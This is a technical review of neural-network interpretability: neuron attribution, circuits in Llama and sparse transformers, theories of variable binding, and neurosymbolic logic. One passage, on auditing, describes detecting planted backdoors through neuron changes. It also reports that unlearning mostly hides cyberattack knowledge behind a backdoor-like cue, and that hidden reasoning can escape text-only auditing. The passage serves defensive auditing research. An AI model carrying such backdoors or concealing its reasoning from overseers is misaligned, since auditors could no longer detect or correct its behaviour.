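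They first had to find the neurons that matter for a given behaviour. Their score for each neuron, its attribution, compares two prompts that differ in one respect. If x is "The parents" and x′ is "The parent", the behaviour m could be the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is". Then

attribution of neuron v = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v,

where v(x) is the neuron's output on x and ∂m/∂v is the change in m for a small change in that output. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 for the plural and 1 for the singular, and each unit of output raises m by 0.4. Its attribution is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. A neuron that responds strongly to the difference but has no effect on the verb scores 0, as does one that affects the verb but responds to both prompts equally.

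A slope is reliable only for small changes, and the difference between two prompts may be large. The usual remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slope at several points between the prompts. Arora and colleagues got better results from RelP, a method that computes the slope in a simplified copy of the model. For example, the gate function SiLU(z) = z × σ(z) is curved, so RelP holds σ(z) at its value for the current prompt, which makes the output proportional to z. RelP also halves the slope wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Otherwise it would attribute ab to a and another ab to b, for a total of twice the product. RelP needs one backward pass through the model, while integrated gradients needed ten in these experiments.

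Neurons looked much worse than SAE features in earlier comparisons, but those comparisons scored the MLP's final output, where each number mixes the contributions of thousands of neurons. When Arora and colleagues scored the neurons before this mixing, the circuits shrank by a factor of about 100. RelP closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

### Faithfulness and completeness

A high attribution is a prediction that a neuron matters. To check a circuit C, Arora and colleagues fixed every neuron outside it at its average output over the dataset, so that those neurons could no longer carry information about the particular prompt. They also did the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and leaving the others free. The two tests give

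faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m(M) is the average behaviour of the whole model, m(C) the behaviour with only the circuit free, m(not C) the behaviour with only the other neurons free, and m(∅) the behaviour with every neuron fixed. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is unfortunate, since a lower score is better.)

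Suppose the plural verb scores 4.5 points higher than the singular in the whole model and 0.5 points higher with every neuron fixed. If the circuit alone gives 4.1, its faithfulness is (4.1 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9. If the other neurons alone give 0.7, the circuit's completeness is (0.7 − 0.5)/(4.5 − 0.5) = 0.05, so the other neurons can do very little without it. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two separate groups of neurons that can each produce the right verb. Either group alone then has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other group can produce the verb without it.

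Arora and colleagues applied these measures to subject-verb agreement in four types of sentence. In the harder types, another noun comes between the subject and its verb, as in "The athlete that the managers like", which is followed by "does", not "do". They selected neurons for each type using 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 other pairs. About 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of those in the model, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness.

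That is a small number, and a person could read 200 neuron labels in an afternoon. But the attention units kept working throughout, so the neurons didn't determine the verb on their own. The connections between neurons are also much harder to interpret. Among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, it took about 100,000 connections to get above 80% faithfulness, which is too many for a person to follow.

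### The Texas circuit in Llama

Arora and colleagues then wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas for the version of Llama that Meta trained to follow instructions. These questions have no natural opposite, so the researchers used a neuron's whole output in the formula instead of the difference in its output between prompts. They kept neurons whose attribution was at least 0.5% of the total score of the model's five most likely next words, and excluded 12 neurons by hand.

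For the Dallas question, this left 257 neurons. An earlier Transluce project had automatically generated descriptions of these neurons. The researchers read the descriptions, picked out 23 neurons with particularly meaningful ones, and sorted those neurons into six groups. Llama's layers are numbered 0 to 31.

| Group | Neurons | Layers | Details from the descriptions | Did steering change the top answer? |
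|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | one English-specific, one multilingual, one for Washington, D.C. | yes |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | one English-specific, one multilingual, one for statehood | no |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | one mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas | yes |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | none given | yes |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | all four mention "capital" | yes |
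| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | one for words ending in "un" | yes |

The groups match those that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku, and their layers roughly follow the order of the reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin. But Arora and colleagues knew the Haiku result when they chose the 23 neurons, and they had 257 descriptions to choose from, so they could expect to find some that fitted. The match is therefore weaker evidence than the experiments on each group.

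The researchers steered each group of neurons by multiplying its outputs by a number α while the model answered. Setting α to 0 switches a group off, 2 doubles its outputs, and −1 reverses their sign. For each group, they selected one value between −4 and 4. Steering changed Llama's top answer for five of the six groups, in ways that fitted the groups' names. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, Llama still named a state capital, but for a different state.

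Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. Other neurons may carry the same information, or the word "state" may be unnecessary given Dallas and "capital". Either way, a neuron can have a high attribution and a sensible description and still make no visible difference to the answer.

Arora and colleagues could change most of the model's answers by adjusting just one neuron in the "say a capital" group. The neuron is in layer 23 and is described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". They multiplied its output by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions, and for most of them they could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The question about Dallas never mentions Texas, so the model must have worked out the state on its own.

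### Whether the chain is symbolic reasoning

Both models appear to chain steps. The answer "Texas" shows only that Llama had represented the state, since it could have reached Austin without using that representation. Suppressing the "Texas" group changed which capital Llama named, which is some evidence that Llama did use it. The swap in Haiku is stronger evidence of chaining, because the researchers replaced the middle step with a particular alternative and got the answer that follows from it.

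The neurons behind each step make the chain look less like symbolic reasoning. A logic program would use one symbol for Dallas, whereas Llama uses a group of two neurons, neither of which is specific to Dallas, judging by their descriptions. One responds mainly to Houston. The name "Dallas" fits what the group does on this prompt, but someone who read the descriptions without knowing the question would probably not choose it. The diagram of six groups also leaves out the other 234 neurons in the circuit, which passed the attribution threshold too.

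It is also unclear how general the second step is. A rule such as "return the capital of y" applies to any y that has a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in features for places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change Haiku's answer, and they suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. This would make sense if Haiku had learned something closer to a table of states than a rule with a variable. But the swaps did work, which is evidence against Haiku having memorized a separate answer for every city.

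Two-step recall is an easy case because both facts are common in training text and the model has to hold only one intermediate result. Lindsey and colleagues found a different kind of intermediate step when Haiku wrote rhyming couplets. After a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Haiku had started the next line. Changing these features changed the last word of the next line. However, the researchers found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

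### Training a model to have small circuits

If 257 neurons are too many to read, one could train a model that needs fewer. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), using small language models trained to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, and they gradually kept fewer. The sparsest models ended with about one nonzero weight in 1,000. A model whose neurons have few connections can't easily spread a concept across many of them, so this training encourages simple circuits.

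Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else fixed at its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than the ones in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

The simplest one closes a piece of quoted text with the right mark, single or double. It has 12 nodes and nine connections. (The nodes include the points where a neuron reads from or writes to the residual stream, so a single neuron can account for three.) It works in two steps:

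1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. The "quote detector" is positive for both kinds of mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head copies the classifier's value from the opening mark to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

An attention head compares a number at the current position, the query, with a number at each earlier position, the key, to set how much it copies from each. Each position's share of the copy is e^(query × key) divided by the sum of these terms over all positions. The quote detector supplies the key here. Suppose the query is 1 and the key is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at 30 other positions. The opening mark's share is 2,981/(2,981 + 30), or 99%. The head then outputs 0.99 times the classifier's value at the opening mark,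 and the model writes a double mark if that value is 1 or a single mark if it is −1.

Each part and connection in this circuit has a name. Its two neurons are about as close to concept-specific neurons that follow a rule as anyone has found in a trained language model. But Gao and colleagues report that only some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across the full range of training text.

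Another circuit is easy to read but implements a procedure that fails on long lists. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. With ten tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But in a nested list of 40 tokens, the two brackets average only 0.05. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would then write one closing bracket instead of two, and they produced this failure. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

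A program that counted brackets would be right at any length, as the carry digit in the MIPS addition program is. The sparse model has learned an approximation that works on typical code but fails to generalize to longer inputs. The model's readability exposed this weakness.

A third circuit uses attention heads to recall, in two steps, whether a variable holds a set or a string. Gao and colleagues chose all three circuits because they looked simple, and each took a researcher roughly a day of work.

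Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. Removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a leading model.

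The researchers would prefer to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activity between the two at each layer. They changed the quote type in the sparse model from double to single and used a bridge to apply the change to the ordinary model, which became much more likely to write a single quote. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line of code with a colon, had a weaker effect.

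*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, as in the small XOR networks, and that the same isn't true of ordinary models.

### Neurons as detectors, controls and clues

Some practical uses don't require tracing a whole chain. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons in open models can replace tools that need extra training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons, based on the passages that activated them most, automatically generated descriptions of them, and the words their outputs make more likely.

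The first use was detection, with a neuron's output serving as a score for whether a text is harmful. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. One would expect roughly this result if a neuron responds to part of a concept such as "harmful" and other neurons cover the rest. But the neurons need no labelled examples, so they may be useful for detecting a new kind of harm that nobody has collected data on.

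To steer the model, Shone and Dunlap added a neuron's fixed output vector to the residual stream while the model generated text. This changed the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. A neuron can steer well and still be a mediocre detector, because steering uses only its output vector, while detection depends on everything that makes the neuron fire.

The remaining experiments concern auditing, the search for behaviour that a model's developers might not know about. Lindsey's reason for examining a model's internals is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so an auditor who reads only the text could miss more of that reasoning.

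Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. They used models that researchers had deliberately given hidden problems, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. The further training reused the neurons' existing functions, so auditors could look for neurons that had changed and read what they do. This helped them find the hidden behaviours.

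Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cyberattacks. A model that has unlearned a subject scores badly on questions about it, but low scores don't show whether the facts are gone. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The methods whose effects generalized seemed to work much like a backdoor, with the dangerous subject itself as the cue.

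## How networks represent variables and roles

To get from Dallas to Austin, a language model has to carry only one item, Texas, from the first step to the second. Other inferences involve several items, and the answer depends on which item has which role. One neuron each for John, Mary and loving isn't enough, because the same three neurons fire for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John", so later neurons can't tell the two sentences apart.

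Distributed patterns alone don't solve this. If each word is a pattern over many neurons and the network simply adds the patterns, the total is the same in either order. Adding patterns also fails to distinguish 4 − 7 from 7 − 4. This is the binding problem that Hinton and his co-authors described for two dots on a grid, with roles in place of coordinates.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn turned this problem into an argument about the mind. They compared "Connectionist" theories, which explain thought by activity spreading through a network, with "Classical" theories, which explain it by operations on structured symbols, as in a computer program. The argument runs roughly as follows:

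1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John.
2. The explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The nodes of a Connectionist network affect one another, but they don't have other meaningful nodes as parts.
4. A network therefore either leaves systematicity unexplained or explains it by implementing a Classical symbol system.

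*Systematicity redux* concludes that Connectionism is either inadequate or not an alternative to the Classical theory.

For the third premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine a network in which a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". The network draws a valid inference, but it would behave the same if someone swapped the labels. Inferring C from "C and D" takes another pair of nodes and another connection. Their Classical machine uses a single rule to write P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. That rule covers A and B, C and D, and any longer expression of the same form. They add that it makes no difference if each node is really a pattern over many units, because the units need not be meaningful parts of the pattern.

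Fodor and Pylyshyn also argue from productivity, the ability to understand indefinitely many sentences. A Turing machine can get more tape without any change to its program, whereas adding units to a network changes its connections. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted that people have this ability, since almost nobody can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat" also nests one clause inside another, and people follow it easily.

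Some connectionists reject the main argument's first premise and hold that human thought is less systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn claim. Others accept that networks implement symbols, but point out that someone still has to explain how neurons do it. Paul Smolensky rejected the third premise by showing how a pattern of activity can represent roles and their fillers in a form that later neurons can use.

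The third premise looks like the weakest. It is true of the network with a node for "A and B", but it can't be true of every network, because Fodor and Pylyshyn accept that a network can implement a Classical system. Their argument works well against having one node for each complete thought. It also raises the fair question of why a network that binds roles correctly came to do so when it could have been wired otherwise.

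### One neuron for each combination

In the essence neural network for the travelling salesman problem, the neuron for the move "from city 3 to city 7" is different from the one for the reverse move. This keeps the roles of origin and destination distinct, but the network needs separate neurons for every pair of cities.

According to the pseudocode by Blazek and Lin, a map with n cities needs n(n − 1) subconcept neurons. The number of differentia neurons is

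n × C(n − 1, 2) + C(n, 2),

where C(a, 2) = a(a − 1)/2 is the number of pairs one can choose from a things. The first term counts comparisons between two destinations from the same city, and the second counts comparisons between a move and its reverse. Blazek and Lin built only the ten-city network, so the other rows below just apply the formulas to larger maps.

| Cities | Subconcept neurons (moves) | Differentia neurons (comparisons) |
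|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 405 |
| 20 | 380 | 3,610 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 490,050 |

A 100-city network built the same way as the ten-city one would need about 1,200 times as many comparisons. It would also need 9,900 training maps, because the ten-city network learned each of its 90 subconcepts from a separate map. Nothing the network learned about leaving city 3 would help it leave city 8, which is the limitation Fodor and Pylyshyn criticized.

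Deep distilling keeps the description of the rule from growing in this way. In the pseudocode, three nested loops run through the cities, and one line compares the distance from city c1 to c2 with the distance from c1 to c3. The program still makes every comparison, but it reuses the same line for ten cities or a million. However, the loops run outside the network, as does the matching of variables in IBM's logical networks.

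### Multiplying people by roles

Smolensky (1987), in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems*, introduced the tensor product representation, in which a network multiplies a pattern for each item by a pattern for its role and adds the results.

In a small example, John = (1, 2) and Mary = (3, 1), and the roles are lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). Binding John to "lover" means multiplying each of John's numbers by each of the role's numbers. This gives 1 × 1, 1 × 1, 2 × 1 and 2 × 1, or (1, 1, 2, 2).

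| Sentence | Lover | Loved | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | (1, 1, 2, 2) | (3, −3, 1, −1) | (4, −2, 3, 1) |
| Mary loves John | (3, 3, 1, 1) | (1, −1, 2, −2) | (4, 2, 3, −1) |

The first and third numbers in the sum are 4 and 3 in both rows because they are John plus Mary, regardless of who loves whom. The second and fourth numbers change sign when the roles change, so the two sentences now have different patterns.

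A later neuron can also recover the person in a given role. For the lover in the first sentence, the calculation multiplies each pair of numbers by the lover pattern, adds the products, and divides by 2, the sum of that pattern's squares. The results are (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) represents John. The same weights applied to the second sentence give (3, 1), which represents Mary. The weights treat the lover as a variable because they work for whoever is in that role.

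If every pattern had a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, each product would belong to one person in one role, and the network would again need one unit per combination, or 3,000 units for 1,000 people and three roles. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, the 1990 journal version, treats such localist codes as special cases. With patterns of 50 numbers for people and three for roles, the network needs only 150 units, but similar people then have similar codes, and small errors can turn one person's code into another's.

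The method has other limitations. Recovery is exact only if no role's pattern is a weighted sum of the others, so patterns of two numbers can't keep three roles fully apart. Nesting also makes the patterns longer. To represent "Tom knows that John loves Mary", the network has to multiply the whole four-number pattern by another role's pattern, which gives eight numbers. Each unit also has to multiply two inputs, which a basic neuron doesn't do. Language models can do this because their gated neurons multiply two weighted sums and their attention heads multiply queries by keys.

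### Firing at the same moment

A network can use the timing of its neurons' firing to show which items belong together. In the early 1990s, Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde built a model of reasoning on this principle, in which a neuron for a role fires in step with the neuron for whatever fills that role.

Suppose the network divides each cycle of activity into three moments and has to represent "Ann gives Bob a book".

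| Moment | Item | Role in giving | Role in owning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann | giver | – |
| 2 | Bob | recipient | owner |
| 3 | the book | gift | thing owned |

The last column comes from the rule "if x gives z to y, then y owns z". The rule needs only two connections, one from "recipient" to "owner" and one from "gift" to "thing owned". Each role neuron fires at the same moment as the neuron that drives it, so "owner" fires in step with Bob and "thing owned" fires in step with the book. This pattern represents that Bob owns the book. The same two connections would work for any other people and gifts. Another rule could then start from owning, so the model can also chain steps.

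This design suits concept-specific neurons better than the tensor product does, because each person and role can keep its own neuron. However, it can hold only a limited number of bindings at once. In *A Survey of Brain-Inspired Mechanisms for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Leon describes a later model of working memory in which slower oscillations allow more bindings and faster ones allow fewer. If two moments must be 10 milliseconds apart to count as different, a 100-millisecond cycle has room for ten items and a 50-millisecond cycle has room for five.

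Synchronized firing also becomes ambiguous when a relation repeats. If John loves Mary and Mary loves Tom, the "lover" neuron fires in step with the neurons for both John and Mary, and the "loved" neuron with those for both Mary and Tom. The timing doesn't show whether John loves Mary or Tom, so the network needs a second set of neurons for loving. Most artificial networks can't use synchrony directly, because their neurons output a single number rather than spikes.

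### Storing an address

Computers bind variables with addresses. A variable's slot in memory can hold the location of a value instead of the value itself, which is called indirection. Leon describes a model of the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia that works similarly. The prefrontal cortex is divided into "stripes", and the activity in one stripe can be the address of another. The basal ganglia act as gates that control when a stripe updates its contents or sends them on.

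For "Mary loves John", stripe 5 might hold the pattern for Mary and stripe 6 the pattern for John. The lover stripe holds the address "5" and the loved stripe holds the address "6". To find the lover, the network reads the address 5 and opens the gate for that stripe, which sends out "Mary". Swapping the two addresses changes the sentence to "John loves Mary" without moving the patterns for Mary and John.

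The lover stripe only handles addresses, so it doesn't need earlier training with Mary in that role. Leon reports that the model generalizes to combinations absent from its training. Another model in the survey uses small groups of neurons as pointers. Rapid changes in connection strength link each group to the neurons for a concept, and the network can then copy a pointer's contents or check whether two pointers match. These simulations show that circuits of neurons could bind variables, but not that brains do it this way, and the designers built in much of the mechanism, such as the gates.

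### Training a network to be systematic

Networks that had to learn binding by gradient descent did badly for a long time. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Kim and Linzen on networks that turned English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object.

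In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*. They used a standard transformer but changed how they trained it. As Leon explains, the training consisted of many short episodes, each with a small invented language. In one episode, "wif" might mean a blue circle and "fep" might mean repeating the previous word three times. The network should then answer "wif fep" with three blue circles, although none of the examples combined those words.

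The words change meaning between episodes, so storing a fixed meaning for "dax" in the weights doesn't help. The network has to infer the meaning from the examples in its input and attach it to the word for that episode. Lake and Baroni's network generalized much as people did on the same kind of task and made similar mistakes.

This was good evidence that a standard network can behave systematically, but weaker evidence about networks in general, because the researchers had designed the training to produce that behaviour and, as Leon notes, the method relies on many generated tasks. More recent studies look inside networks, including language models trained on ordinary text.

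### Abstract roles in Llama

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, on puzzles that follow one of two rules, ABA or ABB. After "dog cup dog" and "tree pen tree", for example, the model has to complete "hat sky" with "hat". Under the ABB rule, the examples would be "dog cup cup" and "tree pen pen", and the answer would be "sky". The researchers picked the words at random, so associations between words couldn't help. Llama answered correctly 95% of the time.

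They propose that Llama solves the puzzle in three stages, each carried out by a different set of attention heads:

1. In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the words in each example and replace a word with its role. The last word of "dog cup dog" becomes an A because it matches the first.
2. In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" use the roles in the finished examples to predict the next role, again A.
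3. In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with that role in the unfinished example, "hat", and copy it to the output.

To find these heads, Yang and colleagues copied activity from one prompt into another. In "dog cup dog" and "cup dog dog", the last word is the same but has a different role. Copying a head's output at that word between the prompts should make Llama start to follow the other rule if the output carries the role, but change nothing if it carries only the word. The researchers measured how much the copying changed the gap between the model's scores for the two possible answers. For example, if "hat" was 4 points ahead of "sky" and the copying put "sky" 2 points ahead, the effect would be 6.

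A fairly small number of heads had large effects, first at the last word of each example and then, in middle layers, at the end of the prompt. Swapping the two words in the unfinished example while keeping the rule identified the retrieval heads in later layers. The abstraction heads' attention also fit the proposal, since at the third word of an example they attended mainly to the first word for ABA and to the second for ABB.

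The highest-scoring heads of all three types seem to help produce the right answer. When the researchers disabled those of any one type, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Disabling low-scoring heads in the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all the heads were gone.

The evidence that these heads handle variables is less conclusive. With these two rules, the next role is A exactly when the rule is ABA, so a head that signals only which rule applies would produce the same results. The symbolic induction heads overlap heavily with heads that other researchers had found to encode which task the examples show (the correlation between the two scores was 0.82), but little with ordinary induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came next (0.13). Distinguishing a symbol from a rule label would require puzzles in which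 the same rule calls for different roles at different points.

Yang and colleagues also found that the outputs of the first two types of head retain some information about the particular word, so the variables are less abstract than those in a logic program, which retain none. This leftover information might explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others even when the logical form is the same.

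### How binding develops in training

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) follows a smaller transformer during training, whereas Llama was examined only after training. The smaller model's task was to read 17-line programs and give the value of a variable. For example, if a program contains the lines k = 2, j = k and w = j, the value of w is 2. The answer could be up to four steps away, and other assignments in the program were distractions.

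The model's accuracy rose in stages. At 12%, the model had learned only that the answer is a digit. It then reached 56% by mostly giving the number on the first or second line, which is often right because long chains tend to start early in the program. Finally, it learned to follow the chain and reached over 99.9% on new programs.

To see how the model followed a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at its start and copied the resulting activity into the original run, one place at a time. The number moved line by line along the chain through successive layers. One attention head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a procedure instead of learning each step separately. But the new programs had the same length and depth as those in training, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't show that it could follow a chain of ten steps.

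The model stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues identified ten directions for the numbers and 26 for the names. Swapping only one set of directions between two programs had the predicted effect 92% of the time for numbers and 87% for names. Each direction combines many values in the stream, so the directions are closer to Smolensky's distributed patterns than to a neuron for each variable.

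The model also kept its shortcut when the answer was on the first line, where it still mostly copied the number to the end without following the chain. A correct answer on such a program is therefore no evidence of binding, even though the model is capable of it.

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why some networks learn abstract roles and others don't. They trained small transformers on ABA and ABB puzzles. For each rule, they averaged the activity at the third word across many examples. Subtracting one average and adding the other should swap the role without changing the word. Their "flip rate" is how often the model then gave the answer that fits the other rule.

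| What varied | Least diverse training | Flip rate | Most diverse training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 200 | near 0% | 100,000 or more | 100% |
| Vocabulary | 50 words | 0% | 500 words or more | close to 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Words that only ever had one role | all | near 0% | none | 98% |

The models with only 200 examples failed to generalize. The model with 100 words and two rules solved new puzzles correctly, but its flip rate was 5%. It had apparently found a statistical method that didn't need abstract roles, and it developed those roles only after much longer training. Diverse data makes such methods less useful, much as Lake and Baroni's changing languages did.

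The type of network mattered much less. The flip rate stayed at about 90% or above when Li and Webb removed transformer features that seem helpful for symbols, such as separate queries and keys. A plain multilayer perceptron with no attention reached 100% in each of five runs, though it needed about twice as many training steps. Nobody yet knows how the perceptron does it. Unlike Llama, the small transformers developed abstraction heads but not the other two types.

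The flip rate is an imperfect measure of abstraction. In one test, Li and Webb trained models on words that each had a fixed role and then reversed the roles. Models with large vocabularies still answered correctly, even though the flip rate for fully fixed roles was close to zero. Those models seem to have followed the rule in a way the flip rate doesn't detect.

A second task required the networks to bind people to attributes. Given "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the answer is "tall". Earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt found that language models solve such problems by adding the same tag, a "binding ID", to a person and the matching attribute. Alice and "friendly" get one tag and Bob and "tall" get another, so the model can find the attribute that has Bob's tag. This resembles binding by synchrony, except that the person and attribute share a pattern instead of timing. Transformers and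 perceptrons both learned the task with a flip rate of 100%, which fell to 44% when every word in training had a fixed role.

These results partly answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why a network would be systematic. When training data is varied, a network does better by learning a general procedure than by memorizing a list of cases. Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably object that this makes systematicity an accident of the data, whereas they think it follows from the structure of the mind. But people also learn from varied experience, so human systematicity might have a similar origin.

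### Tensor products in language models

Smolensky is one of the authors of the paper by McCoy and colleagues, which tests whether ordinary networks arrive at something like tensor products by themselves. The researchers specify the items and roles in an input, then fit a formula to the network's internal activity:

activity ≈ W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

Here fᵢ is the pattern for an item, rᵢ is the pattern for its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one pattern by every number in the other. W and b stretch and shift the result to match the network's coordinates. The researchers then replace the network's real activity with the formula's output and check whether the network still gives the right answer.

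The first tests used small recurrent networks that reverse lists of letters. When each letter's role was its position counted from both ends, the substitute worked in at least 99.98% of cases for all ten networks. It worked poorly when the role was the letter's position from the left only, so the formula doesn't fit just any choice of roles.

The hardest test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three kinds of grammatical change. When McCoy and colleagues replaced the model's own activity for the input with activity computed from the formula, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal on every task. They could also edit a single role. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the pattern for "polite" as a description of the object and added the pattern for "polite" as a description of the subject.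 The model then responded as if the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time on average.

A network could pass these tests with a separate, unrelated code for each combination, such as "cats as subject" and "cats as object". To check for this, McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without some of the combinations, then tested it on those. If the codes were unrelated, the formula would place the affected words correctly only by chance. With three such words and three empty places, that would happen one time in six. The formula did much better than chance for nearly all the networks and tasks, though GPT-OSS's arithmetic was one of the exceptions. Most of these networks therefore don't work like the salesman network, which has a separate neuron for every move.

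The method requires people to propose the roles, and a good fit doesn't show how the network produces the patterns or that it uses every distinction in the formula. The fit is also approximate. McCoy and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct complex sentences from GPT-OSS's activity at the final full stop. It reconstructed 71% of sentences exactly from the real activity, but 96% from the formula's cleaner version of that activity. They conclude that networks come close to being symbol systems but aren't quite, a position between that of Fodor and Pylyshyn and that of people who would do without symbols altogether.

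They also suggest why networks with such codes can still fail on new combinations, as in the hedgehog experiment. Training may shape orderly patterns only for the combinations it includes. The patterns for "hedgehog" as a subject could then fit the formula perfectly even though training never produced the right pattern for "hedgehog" as an object.

The edits to GPT-OSS best indicate where concept-specific neurons could fit in. Changing the activity at a word's own position was usually enough to replace it with another word. Changing a word's role was much less reliable unless the researchers also edited other positions. A neuron for "polite" could supply the word's meaning at that word's position, but it can't specify who is polite. In GPT-OSS, that information depends on patterns spread across the sentence, and a network with a neuron for every concept would still need some similar way to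 relate the concepts.

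## How neurosymbolic systems join a perception network to explicit logic

Neurosymbolic systems use a logic program, instead of patterns of neural activity, to keep track of which item has which role. A neural network takes the raw input and outputs a probability for each possible symbol, such as 0.9 for "this image shows a 0". The program contains rules with variables, and it computes which conclusions follow from the symbols and how probable they are. (IBM's Logical Neural Networks, by contrast, turn the rules themselves into neurons.)

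### Adding two handwritten digits

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced one of the best-known systems of this kind. It extends ProbLog, a programming language that attaches probabilities to facts, by letting a neural network supply some of those probabilities.

Their standard example takes images of two handwritten digits and gives the sum. The program has only two lines, which amount to this:

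1. For any image X, the network gives the probability that X shows each digit from 0 to 9.
2. Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit M, Y shows the digit N, and Z = M + N.

The letters are variables, so the second line works for any pair of images. Each of the network's ten output neurons is meant to be specific to one concept, a single digit, although training uses no labels for individual digits.

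Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 of being a 0 and 0.1 of being a 1. For the second image, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8. The sum can be 1 in two ways, as 0 + 1 or as 1 + 0, so its probability is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

### How the sum trains the digit network

Each training example consists of two images and their correct sum. If the correct sum is 1 and the program gives it a probability P of 0.74, the loss L is −ln 0.74, or 0.30. To lower the loss, gradient descent has to find out how each of the network's outputs affects P. Let a₀ and a₁ be the first image's probabilities of being a 0 and a 1, and b₀ and b₁ the second image's. Then

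P = a₀b₁ + a₁b₀, so ∂P/∂a₀ = b₁ = 0.8 and ∂P/∂a₁ = b₀ = 0.2.

Raising the probability that the first image is a 0 helps four times as much as raising the probability that it is a 1, because the second image is probably a 1. The chain rule carries this signal to any weight θ in the network:

∂L/∂θ = ∂L/∂P × Σ (∂P/∂pᵢ × ∂pᵢ/∂θ),

where the pᵢ are the network's outputs. The program supplies the slopes ∂P/∂pᵢ and ordinary backpropagation supplies ∂pᵢ/∂θ, so neither side needs any information about how the other works inside.

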